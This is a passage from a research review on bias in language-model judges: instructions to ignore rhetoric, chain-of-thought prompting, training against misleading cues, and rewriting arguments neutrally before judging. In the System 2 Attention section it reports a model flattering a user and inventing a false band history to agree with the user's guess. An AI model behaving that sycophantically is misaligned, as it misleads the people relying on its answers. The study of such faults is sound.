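*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested the effect of giving judges stricter instructions to ignore presentation. The judges compared answers with and without a display of citations and source labels, and could declare a tie. When the display was the only difference, GPT-5.5 chose the answer that had it 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. The stricter instructions largely removed this preference.

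The drawback of telling judges to ignore rhetoric appeared in 100 pairs where both answers were right but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step of its support. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. When simply asked to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete one essentially every time, so the citations weren't misleading them here. Zhao and colleagues then told the judges to assess correctness first, use completeness of support as a tiebreaker, and give no credit for citations, length or polish. The share of verdicts for the complete answer fell to 71.5% for Claude and 79.0% for a third judge, DeepSeek V4-Flash. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

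The strictest instruction required a tie whenever both final answers were equally correct, even if their reasoning differed in detail. GPT-5.5 then picked the complete answer only 2% of the time, roughly as instructed. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher on pairs where one answer was plainly wrong, so a test of only obvious errors would not have revealed the problem.

This matters more for arguments than for factual questions. Two arguments can reach the same conclusion when only one of them supports it, and a judge of validity has to tell them apart. An instruction such as "ignore the presentation and consider only whether the answer is correct" draws attention from the reasoning to the conclusion. The prompt needs to specify what still counts as well as what to ignore. In a smaller check on Claude with financial questions, rewording the middle instructions changed little, but adding a rule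 that matching final answers must tie made every verdict a tie.

### Why reasoning first can help or harm

Hwang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting enlarged the effect of persuasion, but Soumik found that it reduced the preference for Markdown over plain prose. Soumik compared nine strategies, including scoring rubrics, swapping the order of the two answers and taking a majority vote over several calls, on five judges. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the preference the most. The bias score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

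The instruction to ignore rhetoric also made some judges more accurate. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer has superficially appealing features, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gained three or four points, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change.

But the improvement disappeared when Soumik combined chain-of-thought prompting with a rubric and swapped the order of the answers. Claude's preference for Markdown rose to 0.73, slightly higher than with no remedy. The same combination gave Claude its best agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, so a judge can agree with people more often without becoming less biased toward formatting. Chain-of-thought prompting also raised GPT-4o's preference for longer answers padded with filler from roughly none (−0.04) to 0.26 on the same scale.

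On MT-Bench, Claude declared a tie in 24% of pairs without chain-of-thought prompting and in 4% with it. If ties also became rarer on the formatting pairs, where a tie is always the right verdict, part of the improvement came from choosing plain prose more often.

Three differences could reconcile Hwang and colleagues' result with Soumik's.

The first is the judge. Soumik used stronger models and asked them for some reasoning even without the remedy, whereas Hwang and colleagues' judge gave only a number without it and wrote an explanation with it. Training matters too. Some models have a "thinking" mode, in which they have been trained to reason at length before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the same small model, Qwen 3 4B, with this mode on and off. Thinking raised its average consistency from 86.6% to 91.8% when a note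 claimed that most people preferred one answer, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse answer had been padded. It also raised accuracy on reasoning tasks from 77% to 96%, which may explain the greater consistency, since a judge that can work out the right answer has less need of hints.

Larger models may gain less from thinking. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, thinking helped small models but helped models of about 30 billion parameters little or not at all.

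The second is the kind of cue. A judge can repeat an appeal, such as "an expert has checked this solution", as a reason for its choice. Markdown isn't a statement, so a judge that has to justify its choice may find it hard to cite bullet points as a reason.

The third is what the judge writes about in its reasoning. A language model bases each word on all the text before it, including its own reasoning. If that reasoning mentions the expert's approval, the appeal appears twice, and the second mention looks like the judge's own finding. If the judge instead recalculates the solution, it produces evidence that the appeal can't provide. "Think step by step" allows either. Structure-first prompting leaves less room for commentary on the author because it makes the judge work through the premises in order.

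Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that judges repeat cues. When their judges preferred the answer with citations, nearly all of the explanations mentioned sources or citations. But the output format put the verdict first, so those explanations may have been after-the-fact justifications. A better test would have the judge reason first, and would compare score changes when its reasoning repeats the appeal with score changes when it doesn't. Even this couldn't prove that repetition causes the bias, because a judge that already finds an appeal convincing is more likely to mention it. Deleting the repeated appeal from the reasoning and asking for the score again would test causation more directly.

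### Are formatting and rhetoric the same problem?

Tests by Yin and colleagues suggest that a warning's effect depends on what it warns about. Warning the judges about invented authority improved their accuracy by 12 to 24 points, but warning them about formatting changed two to four verdicts out of 500, always for the worse. Formatting left less room for improvement, since the judges already chose the correct answer over a well-formatted wrong one at least 91% of the time.

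Differences between the tests probably explain why Yin and colleagues found that high accuracy while Soumik measured a strong preference for Markdown. Yin and colleagues used arithmetic problems with one right answer, while Soumik's pairs had the same content. Formatting apparently decides many cases when the content is the same, but few when a judge can check the answer. It is therefore most dangerous when arguments are of similar quality.

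A judge that resists one kind of cue may not resist another. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which measures how often a cue turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attractive formatting did this 22.1% of the time and citations 3.1%. Yin and colleagues, using a later Claude model and different questions, found that citations had a larger effect than formatting. A test with Markdown is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will handle the nurse and the expert in the bus-fare texts.

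Formatting is also safer for a judge to ignore than rhetoric. Removing bullet points rarely changes what an argument claims, but removing an expert's opinion may remove one of its premises. Although an expert's approval has no bearing on whether the steps of a mathematical solution are right, what experts have found may be the best evidence available in an argument about vaccine safety. A judge told to disregard all appeals to authority would ignore that evidence.

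### Training judges to discount the cues

Someone who can train the judge has another option. For JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that emphasized a misleading cue, such as a confident tone, and trained judges to prefer the correct answer anyway. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is added) / (verdicts that were correct without it)

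For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 26.9% before training, 20.7% after ordinary training and 10.8% after training with the misleading cues. Compared with ordinary training, this cost a little general accuracy:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Training with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| JudgeBench | 53.4 | 49.7 |
| RMB | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| RM-Bench | 61.8 | 59.3 |

These results came from using one such example for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy on RMB fell to 53.2% and the bias sensitivity rate was no better, at 11.9%.

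The trained judge may also have learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer. It chose the better answer 72.1% of the time on the original pairs and 77.4% after the cues were added. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. In most of the benchmark's style tests, the worse answer gains the cue and the better one loses it, so distrusting the cue raises the judge's accuracy, as it did on the training data.

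On the benchmark, models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, had overall rates of about 12%, compared with 35.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had a rate of 12.4%, so general ability rather than reasoning may explain much of the difference.

### A baseline instruction for arguments

None of these studies tested everyday arguments, and most used questions whose answers a judge could check. Validity is checkable too, at least in arguments as short as the bus-fare texts, so there is reason to expect a well-written instruction to help. For those texts it might read:

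> Decide whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Eloquence, plainness, confident language, emotional imagery and praise for the reasoning do not count for or against the argument. A statement of fact or an expert's finding still counts as a premise if the conclusion relies on it.

The first sentence gives the judge a question to answer, which "ignore rhetoric" alone does not. The second names the cues, as the successful warnings did. The third protects evidence the judge might otherwise discard, and the last addresses overcorrection. Only testing can show whether the instruction works. The two comparisons most likely to reveal a failure are the ornate valid text against the plain invalid one, which tests for overcorrection, and the two plain texts against each other, which tests for lost sensitivity to reasoning.

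Anyone testing a more elaborate fix should keep this instruction in place for the comparison. Otherwise a rewriting step could get credit for an improvement that these four sentences of instruction would have achieved without a second call to the model.

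## Rewriting arguments in a neutral style before judging

Neutral rewriting removes rhetoric before the judge sees the arguments, whereas an instruction to ignore rhetoric leaves it in the text. The drawback is that the rewriter, the model that restates the arguments, has to separate rhetoric from substance, and a mistake changes the argument before the judge sees it.

### The procedure

The same model and prompt should be used to rewrite every text, including texts that are already plain, and the judge should receive only the rewrites. Otherwise the rewriter's accidental changes, such as fixing typos, will favor some texts over others.

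*Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) includes a good starting point, a prompt for rewriting mathematical solutions. The rewrite must use "a single uniform plain-prose voice" with short paragraphs, no headings or bullet lists, and simple connecting words such as "First" and "Therefore". It must keep the meaning and order of every statement, number and equation, reproduce the final answer character for character, and stay between 85% and 115% of the original length. The rewriter may not add anything, even a remark like "this checks out", and must leave anything that looks wrong "exactly as written". A rewrite that changes the final answer or strays too far in length fails an automatic check, and the rewriter gets up to two more tries.

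Lee and colleagues also don't show the rewriter the original problem, and *RealMath-Eval* takes the same precaution with student work. A rewriter that sees the problem might work out the answer and inadvertently correct the solution. For arguments, the equivalent precaution is to withhold the marking instructions and any opposing argument.

This prompt isn't enough for persuasive writing, because it forbids the rewriter to remove anything. Applied to the ornate invalid bus-fare text, it would produce something like this:

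> Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders. A night nurse counts her coins at a cold bus stop. Our city gained riders. A transport expert considers this reasoning correct. Therefore, our city scrapped its fares.

The rewrite removes the excited tone but keeps the expert's approval, and invented authority misled judges more than any other cue in the tests by Yin and colleagues. A rewriter has to be able to delete parts of an argument, so it needs rules about what to delete.

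### Deciding what counts as rhetoric

A neutral rewrite can delete words that only express the author's confidence, such as "clearly", "obviously" and "the facts leave no room for doubt", but it should keep words that are part of the claim, such as "probably", "some", "most", "usually" and "only". One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the conclusion turns out to be false. If the city kept its fares, someone who wrote "our city clearly scrapped its fares" was wrong, while someone who wrote "our city probably scrapped its fares" may not have been. Deleting words like "clearly" hides the author's overconfidence. This doesn't matter to a judge who assesses only validity, but one who also marks authors down for overclaiming would need to see the original.

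The rewriter can remove an expert's opinion of the reasoning but should keep an expert's evidence about the subject. "A leading transport expert calls the reasoning unanswerable" is only praise, so the rewriter can cut it. "A transport expert counted riders in twelve cities and found increases in all of them" supports the first premise, so the rewriter should keep it, including the expert's field. Research on biased judges often treats citations as decoration. *Inside the Unfair Judge*, for example, has a model insert a plausible academic citation into an answer and counts any change in score as bias. That makes sense for an invented citation. The rewriter can remove a real citation if the judge rates only validity, but must keep it if the judge also rates soundness.

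Emotional material is harder to rewrite neutrally because it can be a reason as well as an appeal. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, use a speech from the British Parliament in favor of making pet abduction an offense. The speaker complains that the law treats stealing "a treasured family pet" as no more serious than stealing a phone or a wallet, calls this an insult, and mentions the trauma that owners suffer. A rewriter can drop "treasured" and "insult", but has to keep the trauma because it is the reason for treating the two thefts differently. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about fear, which is a justified response to a burning house.

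The bus-fare nurse shows that the same sentence can be a reason in one argument and decoration in another. Her difficulty affording the bus is evidence that fares are a burden, so it supports the conclusion that the city *should* scrap them, but it is irrelevant to whether the city *did*. The rewriter should keep any sentence that the author offers as a reason, even an irrelevant one. If an author writes "a nurse is counting her coins, so our city must have scrapped its fares", the irrelevance is the flaw that the judge is supposed to find. When it is unclear whether the author offers a sentence as a reason, it is safer to keep it in plain words.

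Loaded words sit inside the premises, so deleting whole sentences won't remove them. Chen and colleagues had four models add emotion to fallacious arguments. With three of the models, loaded words made the fallacy hardest for human readers to identify, while separate sentences of imagery interfered least on average. Loaded words can also change a claim. One rewrite in the study said that people "hate" K-pop where the original said they "don't like" it. A neutral rewriter that sees only the "hate" version can't recover the milder original, so it should write "strongly dislike" to keep the strength of the claim.

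The rewriter should treat analogies the same way as emotional facts. "Charging for the bus is like charging for the sidewalk" may be the author's main reason for free buses, so the rewriter should keep the comparison and, if the author explains what the two things have in common, state that plainly. "Fares are a millstone around the city's neck" only means that fares harm the city, so the rewriter can say that instead.

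Repetition can sway a judge even when it adds no information. Lee and colleagues had judges choose among competing solutions, then showed them the same set again with a rival solution included twice, word for word. The judges abandoned 18.9% of their correct choices, compared with 11.7% when they saw the original set again. A rewriter should therefore merge statements of the same point, but only if they all serve as premises or all serve as the conclusion. The argument "buses should be free because it is right that nobody should pay for them" is circular, and merging its two halves would delete its only premise and, with it, the circularity.

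### A prompt for arguments and its result

A prompt that follows these rules might read:

> Rewrite the text in plain prose, without headings, lists or emphasis. Keep the conclusion, every reason the author gives, all numbers, and the order of the reasoning. Keep words that limit a claim, such as "some", "only" and "probably". Remove praise for the argument, expressions of confidence, and imagery or emotional appeals that the author does not offer as reasons. Replace loaded words with plain words of the same strength. Make each point once, unless it serves as both a reason and the conclusion. Do not correct, complete or comment on the reasoning. If you are unsure whether a statement is a reason, keep it in plain words.

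Applied correctly to the ornate invalid text, these rules give:

> Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders. Our city gained riders. Therefore, our city scrapped its fares.

The fallacy remains because the first premise still uses "every city" rather than "only cities". The ornate valid text becomes three sentences in the same style, so a judge can compare the two rewrites only on their reasoning.

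The rewrite has 18 words and the original has 52, so the rewrite would fail the length check that Lee and colleagues use. Dropping the check is risky, since an unexpectedly short rewrite is a good sign that a premise was lost. One solution is to split the work into two calls. The first deletes rhetoric and lists what it deleted, and the second restyles what remains within the 85% to 115% limit. This requires an extra call per text, but a person can quickly check the list to see whether the rewriter deleted a reason.

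### System 2 Attention

An early version of this technique dealt with opinions in users' questions. *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) has a model rewrite a prompt x to leave out opinions or irrelevant material, written x′ ~ S2A(x), and then answer the rewritten prompt, written y ~ LLM(x′). The name refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

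The main target was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In one example, a user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and hesitantly guessed Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat congratulated the user and made up a history of Depp's time in the band. When the rewritten question left out the guess, the model correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

Weston and Sukhbaatar tested 200 trivia prompts containing opinions like this one, some of them correct:

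| What the model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.8% |
| Original prompt and an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Original prompt and the rewrite | 74.5% |
| Rewrite only | 80.3% |
| Question without any opinion | 82.0% |

The opinions lowered the model's accuracy by about 19 points. The instruction recovered less than half of that loss. The rewrite recovered nearly all of it, but only when the model could no longer see the original text. This is the best evidence for hiding the original from a judge.

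Rewriting also removed useful hints. When the user suggested the right answer, the model given only the instruction was correct 92% of the time, better than when the user gave no opinion. Rewriting removed this advantage. A rewriter that deletes an expert's testimony from an argument likewise removes useful information.

In another experiment, the model commented on an argument after the user said that they liked it, disliked it, had written it or hadn't. GPT-4 rated the sentiment S of each comment from −5 to 5, and the researchers calculated objectivity as 5 − |S|. Rewriting raised average objectivity from 2.23 to 3.82, which is higher than the 3.0 the model got when users gave no opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the rewrites also toned down persuasive language in the arguments themselves. However, lukewarm comments score well on this measure even when an argument deserves strong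 praise or criticism, so the result doesn't show that the model became a better judge.

These results are for a 2023 model, and there appears to be no retest of the method on current ones. Newer judges may gain less from it, since Yin and colleagues' tests of warnings suggest that they respond better to instructions. Later research has also paid more attention to the opposite fault, in which models ignore good evidence in their prompts. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) classes System 2 Attention as input filtering and notes that work on this fault has mostly been separate from work on sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that deferred less to users also took up less of the well-supported information they were given, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. That study tested warnings and direct changes to the models'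 internal activity, so its results may not apply to rewriting. One advantage of rewriting is that anyone can compare the output with the original and see whether evidence went missing.

### Plain rewrites of mathematical solutions

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct test of plain rewriting. They wanted to find the right answer when several models disagree. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen, Phi, GLM and Nemotron) attempted 220 competition mathematics problems, with a target of three complete solutions per model for each problem. The researchers then formed four pools of three models each. When the models in a pool disagreed on a problem, each one read one solution for each distinct answer and picked the answer it judged correct, or none.

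The judges did this once with the original solutions and once with versions that Qwen had rewritten using the prompt described above. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, before and after rewriting:

| Models in the pool | Qwen as judge | Phi as judge | GLM as judge | Nemotron as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Phi, GLM | 60.8 → 60.8 | 65.0 → 70.7 | 62.4 → 63.8 | – |
| Qwen, Phi, Nemotron | 62.1 → 63.9 | 68.2 → 70.6 | – | 57.8 → 58.1 |
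| Qwen, GLM, Nemotron | 55.7 → 54.8 | – | 54.2 → 59.4 | 50.4 → 51.9 |
| Phi, GLM, Nemotron | – | 65.2 → 64.2 | 65.1 → 67.9 | 63.7 → 60.9 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points across the twelve settings. It rose in eight, stayed the same in one and fell in three. If rewriting had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the eleven changes would still be rises about 11% of the time. The settings also share problems and solutions, so they are not independent tests. GLM improved in all three of its pools, while Qwen, which did the rewriting, hardly changed.

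Lee and colleagues then removed the rewriting step from their full system, which includes a second round of judging. Accuracy on the problems where the models had initially disagreed fell from 63.4% to 61.3%. The percentages in the paper imply about 120 such problems per pool, so rewriting added two or three correct answers in each. Using GLM or Nemotron as the rewriter instead of Qwen changed average accuracy by between −2.4 and +1.3 points. Those figures cover all 220 problems and come from single runs, but they suggest the choice of rewriter could matter as much as whether to rewrite at all.

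Some of the gain may have come from disguising the judges' own solutions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting two models' answers in a shared style reduced but did not eliminate judges' preference for their own answers.

A simpler option is to strip out the formatting with a program and leave the wording alone. Soumik found that four of five judges chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time, and recommends either normalizing formatting before judging or telling judges to ignore it. To compare stripping the formatting with a full rewrite, Lee and colleagues took solutions from different models that reached the same answer to the same problem. They measured how far apart the solutions were in Phi's internal representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes from a text. Removing the formatting brought the solutions 1.7% closer,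 and a full rewrite brought them 8.2% closer, so wording accounts for more of the difference than formatting does. But these distances don't show how much of the improvement in accuracy would have come from stripping the formatting alone.

More than 90% of the distance remained after a full rewrite. Part of it must be differences in the mathematics, which a rewrite should preserve, but some of the original style remained too. A simple classifier that used only rhetorical markers identified which of three models had written a solution 88.8% of the time before rewriting and 79.7% afterward, compared with 33% for guessing. With formatting features, its accuracy fell further, from 94.1% to 72.2%. The rewriter therefore removed formatting more effectively than rhetorical habits, which are the bigger concern in persuasive writing.

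A bluff can survive the rewrite, as one of the printed examples shows. The problem is to count the ways to divide a 20 × 24 rectangle into 4 × 5 rectangles. A wrong solution gives the answer as one, based on a "standard" argument that it never presents. The rewriter followed its instructions by keeping the appeal to this argument, which is part of the solution's content, so the judge still has to notice that the proof is missing.

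### Student work that a judge had badly misgraded

*RealMath-Eval* reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers took 72 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points, rewrote each in a standard format that kept its reasoning and errors, and had the judge mark it again. Of the new marks, 64 (88.9%) were still wrong by at least two points, and only two matched the expert's exactly.

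Even the eight improvements may not be due to style. The researchers chose these solutions because the judge had marked them inaccurately, so some marks would probably have moved closer to the expert's if the judge had marked the originals again. The study doesn't report doing this. It also didn't rewrite solutions that the judge had marked correctly, so it can't show whether rewriting would have introduced new errors.

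The prompt also asked for formal textbook language rather than plain prose, with numbered steps and phrases such as "It follows that", which could make weak work look more competent. In the four cases that the paper describes in detail, the judge had already been too generous, giving 11, 7, 14 and 10 marks out of 14 where the expert gave 2, 1, 9 and 5, and more formal wording was unlikely to correct that.

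These cases also suggest why a plainer style might not have helped. In the first, the student made an early mistake and did the rest of the work with the wrong function. The judge identified the mistake but gave credit for the later steps, while the expert's marking scheme gave almost none. In the third, the student reached the right area for a triangle without showing all the algebra, and the judge treated the missing steps as done. In both cases, the judge interpreted the work correctly but disagreed with the expert about how many marks it deserved, which calls for clearer marking rules. Similarly, a judge that recognizes that the bus-fare conclusion doesn't follow, but gives the argument 7 out of 10 for being on the right track, will do so whatever style the argument is written in.

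Both studies are consistent with style being a minor cause of error in marking mathematics, even though their results seem to conflict. Without rewriting, the system built by Lee and colleagues got 38.7% of the disputed problems wrong. Rewriting lowered this by 2.1 percentage points, or about one error in eighteen. In *RealMath-Eval*, rewriting fixed at most one severe error in nine. However, the solutions in both studies came from models and students who were trying to solve problems. Style could cause a larger share of the errors in judging texts written to persuade.

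### Everyday arguments

No study seems to have removed the rhetoric from everyday arguments and then measured whether a model judge got better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Chen and Eger come closest, but they measured how convincing the arguments were.

The study used 250 pairs of arguments in English and German from parliamentary debates, an online debate site and a set of written arguments on topics such as health and law. Each pair contained an emotional and an unemotional argument for the same side of the same question. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument without emotion and the unemotional one with it. Human readers and eleven language models then said which argument was more convincing, first for the original pair and then with one or both of the rewrites substituted. Comparing each rewrite with a different argument, rather than with its own original, made it harder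 for readers to rely on a general belief about whether emotion belongs in arguments.

The models' choices stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the model, and human readers' choices stayed the same in about 54% to 62%. When the models' choices changed, they usually favored the more emotional version, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which favored the less emotional one. For human readers, emotion helped more often than it hurt in the parliamentary debates, but in the German arguments on health, law and similar topics it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%.

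The figures combine comparisons in which emotion was removed with others in which it was added, so they don't show that neutral rewriting would change a third to a half of a judge's verdicts. The study also had no emotion-neutral paraphrase as a control, though it limited random disagreement by taking each model's majority choice over five runs.

The prompt for removing emotion was also looser than the one Lee and colleagues used. It called for an argument "with the same stance for the same topic", rephrased in a similar style and length, but didn't require the reasons to stay the same. Crowdworkers checked 50 of the rewrites, half with emotion removed and half with it added, and rated their similarity of content 4.5 out of 5 on average. A score of 4 means the same claims with minor differences in detail. That is close enough for a study of convincingness, but it may not be for judging validity,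 since changing "every" to "only" in the bus-fare argument would look like a minor difference.

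## Checking that the rewrite has not changed the argument

A judge that sees only the rewrite can't tell whether the rewriter changed the argument. Anyone who uses neutral rewriting therefore has to check that the rewrites make the same arguments as the originals, flaws included.

### How a rewrite can mislead the judge

The most harmful change is a repair, because it removes the fault that the judge is supposed to find. The plain invalid bus-fare argument ends with "so our city scrapped its fares". A rewriter might produce this:

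> Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders. Our city also gained riders, which may suggest that it scrapped its fares.

The rewrite weakens the conclusion, though it keeps both premises, has a neutral tone and is about the right length. The author claimed that the city scrapped its fares, but the rewritten conclusion is only that the ridership figures may suggest it did. The premises reasonably support this weaker conclusion, so a judge will probably approve the argument. The change is visible in the hedge, which is not in the original. A rewriter can also repair an argument by adding a premise that makes the conclusion follow.

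There is some indirect evidence that models repair reasoning without being told to. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models continued partly written solutions that contained planted errors. Every model corrected some of the errors, but while some models stated their corrections, others made them implicitly. Continuing a solution is a different task from rewriting one, but a model that made implicit corrections while rewriting would remove flaws without showing that it had done so.

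Repair is one of five changes to look for:

| Change | Possible effect on a bus-fare text | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a faulty inference | "So our city scrapped its fares" becomes "which may suggest that it scrapped its fares" | A new hedge, a new "only" or a new linking premise |
| Dropping a premise or qualifier | "Every city" becomes "cities", which allows exceptions, so the valid argument no longer guarantees its conclusion | A reason, or a word such as "every" or "probably", is missing |
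| Improving weak texts more than strong ones | A muddled argument gains a clear order, while a clear one stays as it was | Weak texts change more, and their scores rise more |
| Shifting the stance | "Our city should scrap its fares" becomes "free buses have benefits and drawbacks" | The conclusion is missing or closer to neutral |
| Imposing the rewriter's own manner | "Gained riders" becomes "experienced ridership growth" in every text | The same phrases appear across rewrites but in none of the originals |

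Uneven improvement is the hardest to spot, because each rewrite may look acceptable on its own and the problem shows up only when groups are compared. If rewriting already plain texts raises the average score of the invalid arguments by two points and leaves the average for the valid ones unchanged, the rewriter is making the invalid arguments more persuasive.

Neutral rewriting is partly meant to give arguments the same style, which does no harm if that style is plain. The style becomes a problem if the judge happens to favor it or if it obscures the reasoning. For example, "Fare elimination was associated with ridership growth" sounds neutral, but it leaves out the original claim that every city gained riders.

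### What models do to arguments when they rewrite them

The most detailed study of this is by Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*. They had six open models rewrite student essays and very short argumentative texts, some of them in German, and compared the rewrites with the originals on 57 measures, from word length to ratings of persuasiveness. The two smallest models wrote barely legible text, which left four for the analysis.

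Huber and Niklaus asked the models to improve the arguments, not to neutralize them, and the main prompt included examples of human revisions. The results therefore show what a model tends to do when it has wide freedom to revise, but not how often a strict prompt like the one for the bus-fare texts would fail.

The number of premises fell in every set of texts. The table gives averages per text, with the merges and deletions counted for the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

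| Texts | Sentences in the original | Merges | Deleted sentences | Change in number of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on self-driving cars, first draft | 25.4 | 5.5 | 0.3 | −4.9 |
| Same essays, second draft | 28.3 | 6.8 | 0.4 | −6.6 |
| Same essays, third draft | 32.8 | 7.8 | 0.7 | −8.9 |
| Other student essays | 16.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| Very short arguments | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

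Counting premise sentences is a poor way to find out whether a rewriter dropped a reason. The count fell by nearly nine premises per essay, but most of them probably survived. The program that counted premises gave each sentence a single label, so two premises merged into one sentence counted as one. It was also right only about 77% of the time. On average, the models merged several sentences per essay and deleted less than one.

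The changes in length are more worrying. The models shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average but lengthened the very short arguments by about 40%, apparently by adding detail. A short argument isn't necessarily weak, but a rewriter that adds to thin arguments and shortens full ones will make them look more alike than they are. When an essay cited sources, the Llama model sometimes added invented ones.

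The model was less likely to fix bad reasoning. One essay argued that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs. The model neither explained nor removed this claim, and Huber and Niklaus concluded that it doesn't seem to check an argument's logic. Leaving flawed logic in place is an advantage in a neutral rewriter, although it would be a weakness in an editor. A few examples aren't enough to establish how often flaws survive.

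Huber and Niklaus also compared originals and rewrites themselves, without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. They agreed on about 66% of the texts. Models' ratings of persuasiveness and coherence rose almost everywhere. Huber and Niklaus take this as a sign that the changes didn't compromise the arguments, but the coherence rating covered "validity of reasoning", so a rewrite that silently repaired flawed reasoning would have raised it as well. A faithful rewrite of an already plain argument shouldn't make its reasoning look better, so someone testing a neutral rewriter should treat a rise in such ratings as a warning.

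Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave the same essays on self-driving cars to newer models, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reads, in part, "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". The edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the premise, which now counts against the conclusion. A judge reading this version would attribute the model's mistake to the student.

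Abdulhai and colleagues also found that edits tended to push the essays toward supporting self-driving cars. In another example, a student listed the arguments for and against the cars before siding with them, and a general revision by GPT-5 mini cut the list of objections. General revisions also used more emotional language than the drafts, with 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. Without strict instructions, a rewriter can therefore add the emotional language that neutral rewriting is meant to remove.

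Two features of the study make it hard to estimate a failure rate from these examples. In the main experiments, the models also received an expert's advice on how to improve each draft, which may have led them to change the content. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured changes of meaning with embeddings (numerical representations of a text), which depend on vocabulary as well as meaning, so the size of a shift doesn't prove whether the claims changed.

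Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement may not help much. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rework 300 personal stories and measured 13 style features. The average effect size (roughly, the change divided by the usual variation between texts) was 1.11 when the prompt used "improve" and 1.16 when it used only "rewrite". All three models moved all 13 features in the same direction, toward a more polished style with longer words, more varied vocabulary and more commas and dashes, so switching to another company's model won't avoid the problem. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the effect by about a third.

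Van Nuenen found that words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer in rewritten text, even when the prompt asked the model to preserve the author's voice. This matters more for arguments than for stories, because in an argument those words show which statement supports which. A prompt for neutral rewriting should tell the model to keep them and to add none where the author left the connection unstated.

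### Human checks on plain rewrites

SciStyleBench's plain versions are closer to neutral rewriting, because the model that wrote them had to remove rhetorical packaging while keeping the research idea. Ji and colleagues had two people compare 40 rewrites in each of six styles with their sources. The annotators judged whether each rewrite kept the substance (the research question, method, constraints and so on) and whether the idea still seemed equally good:

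| Style of the rewrite | Kept the substance | Kept the perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Plain | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Verbose | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Overconfident | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Visionary | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Visionary, novel and useful all at once | 87.5% | 82.5% |

The plain rewrites did well, and the most inflated style did worst. It makes sense that adding rhetoric changes an idea more often than removing it, since a model that has to make an idea sound visionary needs something to be visionary about. But 95.0% of 40 is 38, so the comparison is between two failures and five, which could easily be chance. The true rate for plain rewrites could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. (The table covers 240 pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, Ji and colleagues give an overall figure of 93.1% for 320 pairs, compared with 92.5% here.)

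Even a 5% failure rate could matter. Lee and colleagues found that plain rewriting raised judges' accuracy on disputed mathematics problems by about two percentage points, net of any harm the rewriter did. With a gain that small, a slightly less faithful rewriter could have made the judges less accurate.

These checks also leave out the most important case, flawed ideas that a rewriter might repair. The source ideas came from papers accepted at leading conferences, so most of them probably had no glaring faults. A model could keep the substance of 95% of sound ideas and still fix the flaws in half of the unsound ones. To test this, someone would have to rewrite SciStyleBench's flawed variants plainly and count how many remain flawed.

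### When the judge rewrites the other side's answer

The choice of rewriter matters, as do its instructions. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried two methods to stop model judges from favoring their own answers. One worked, but the other, which looks a lot like style normalization, backfired.

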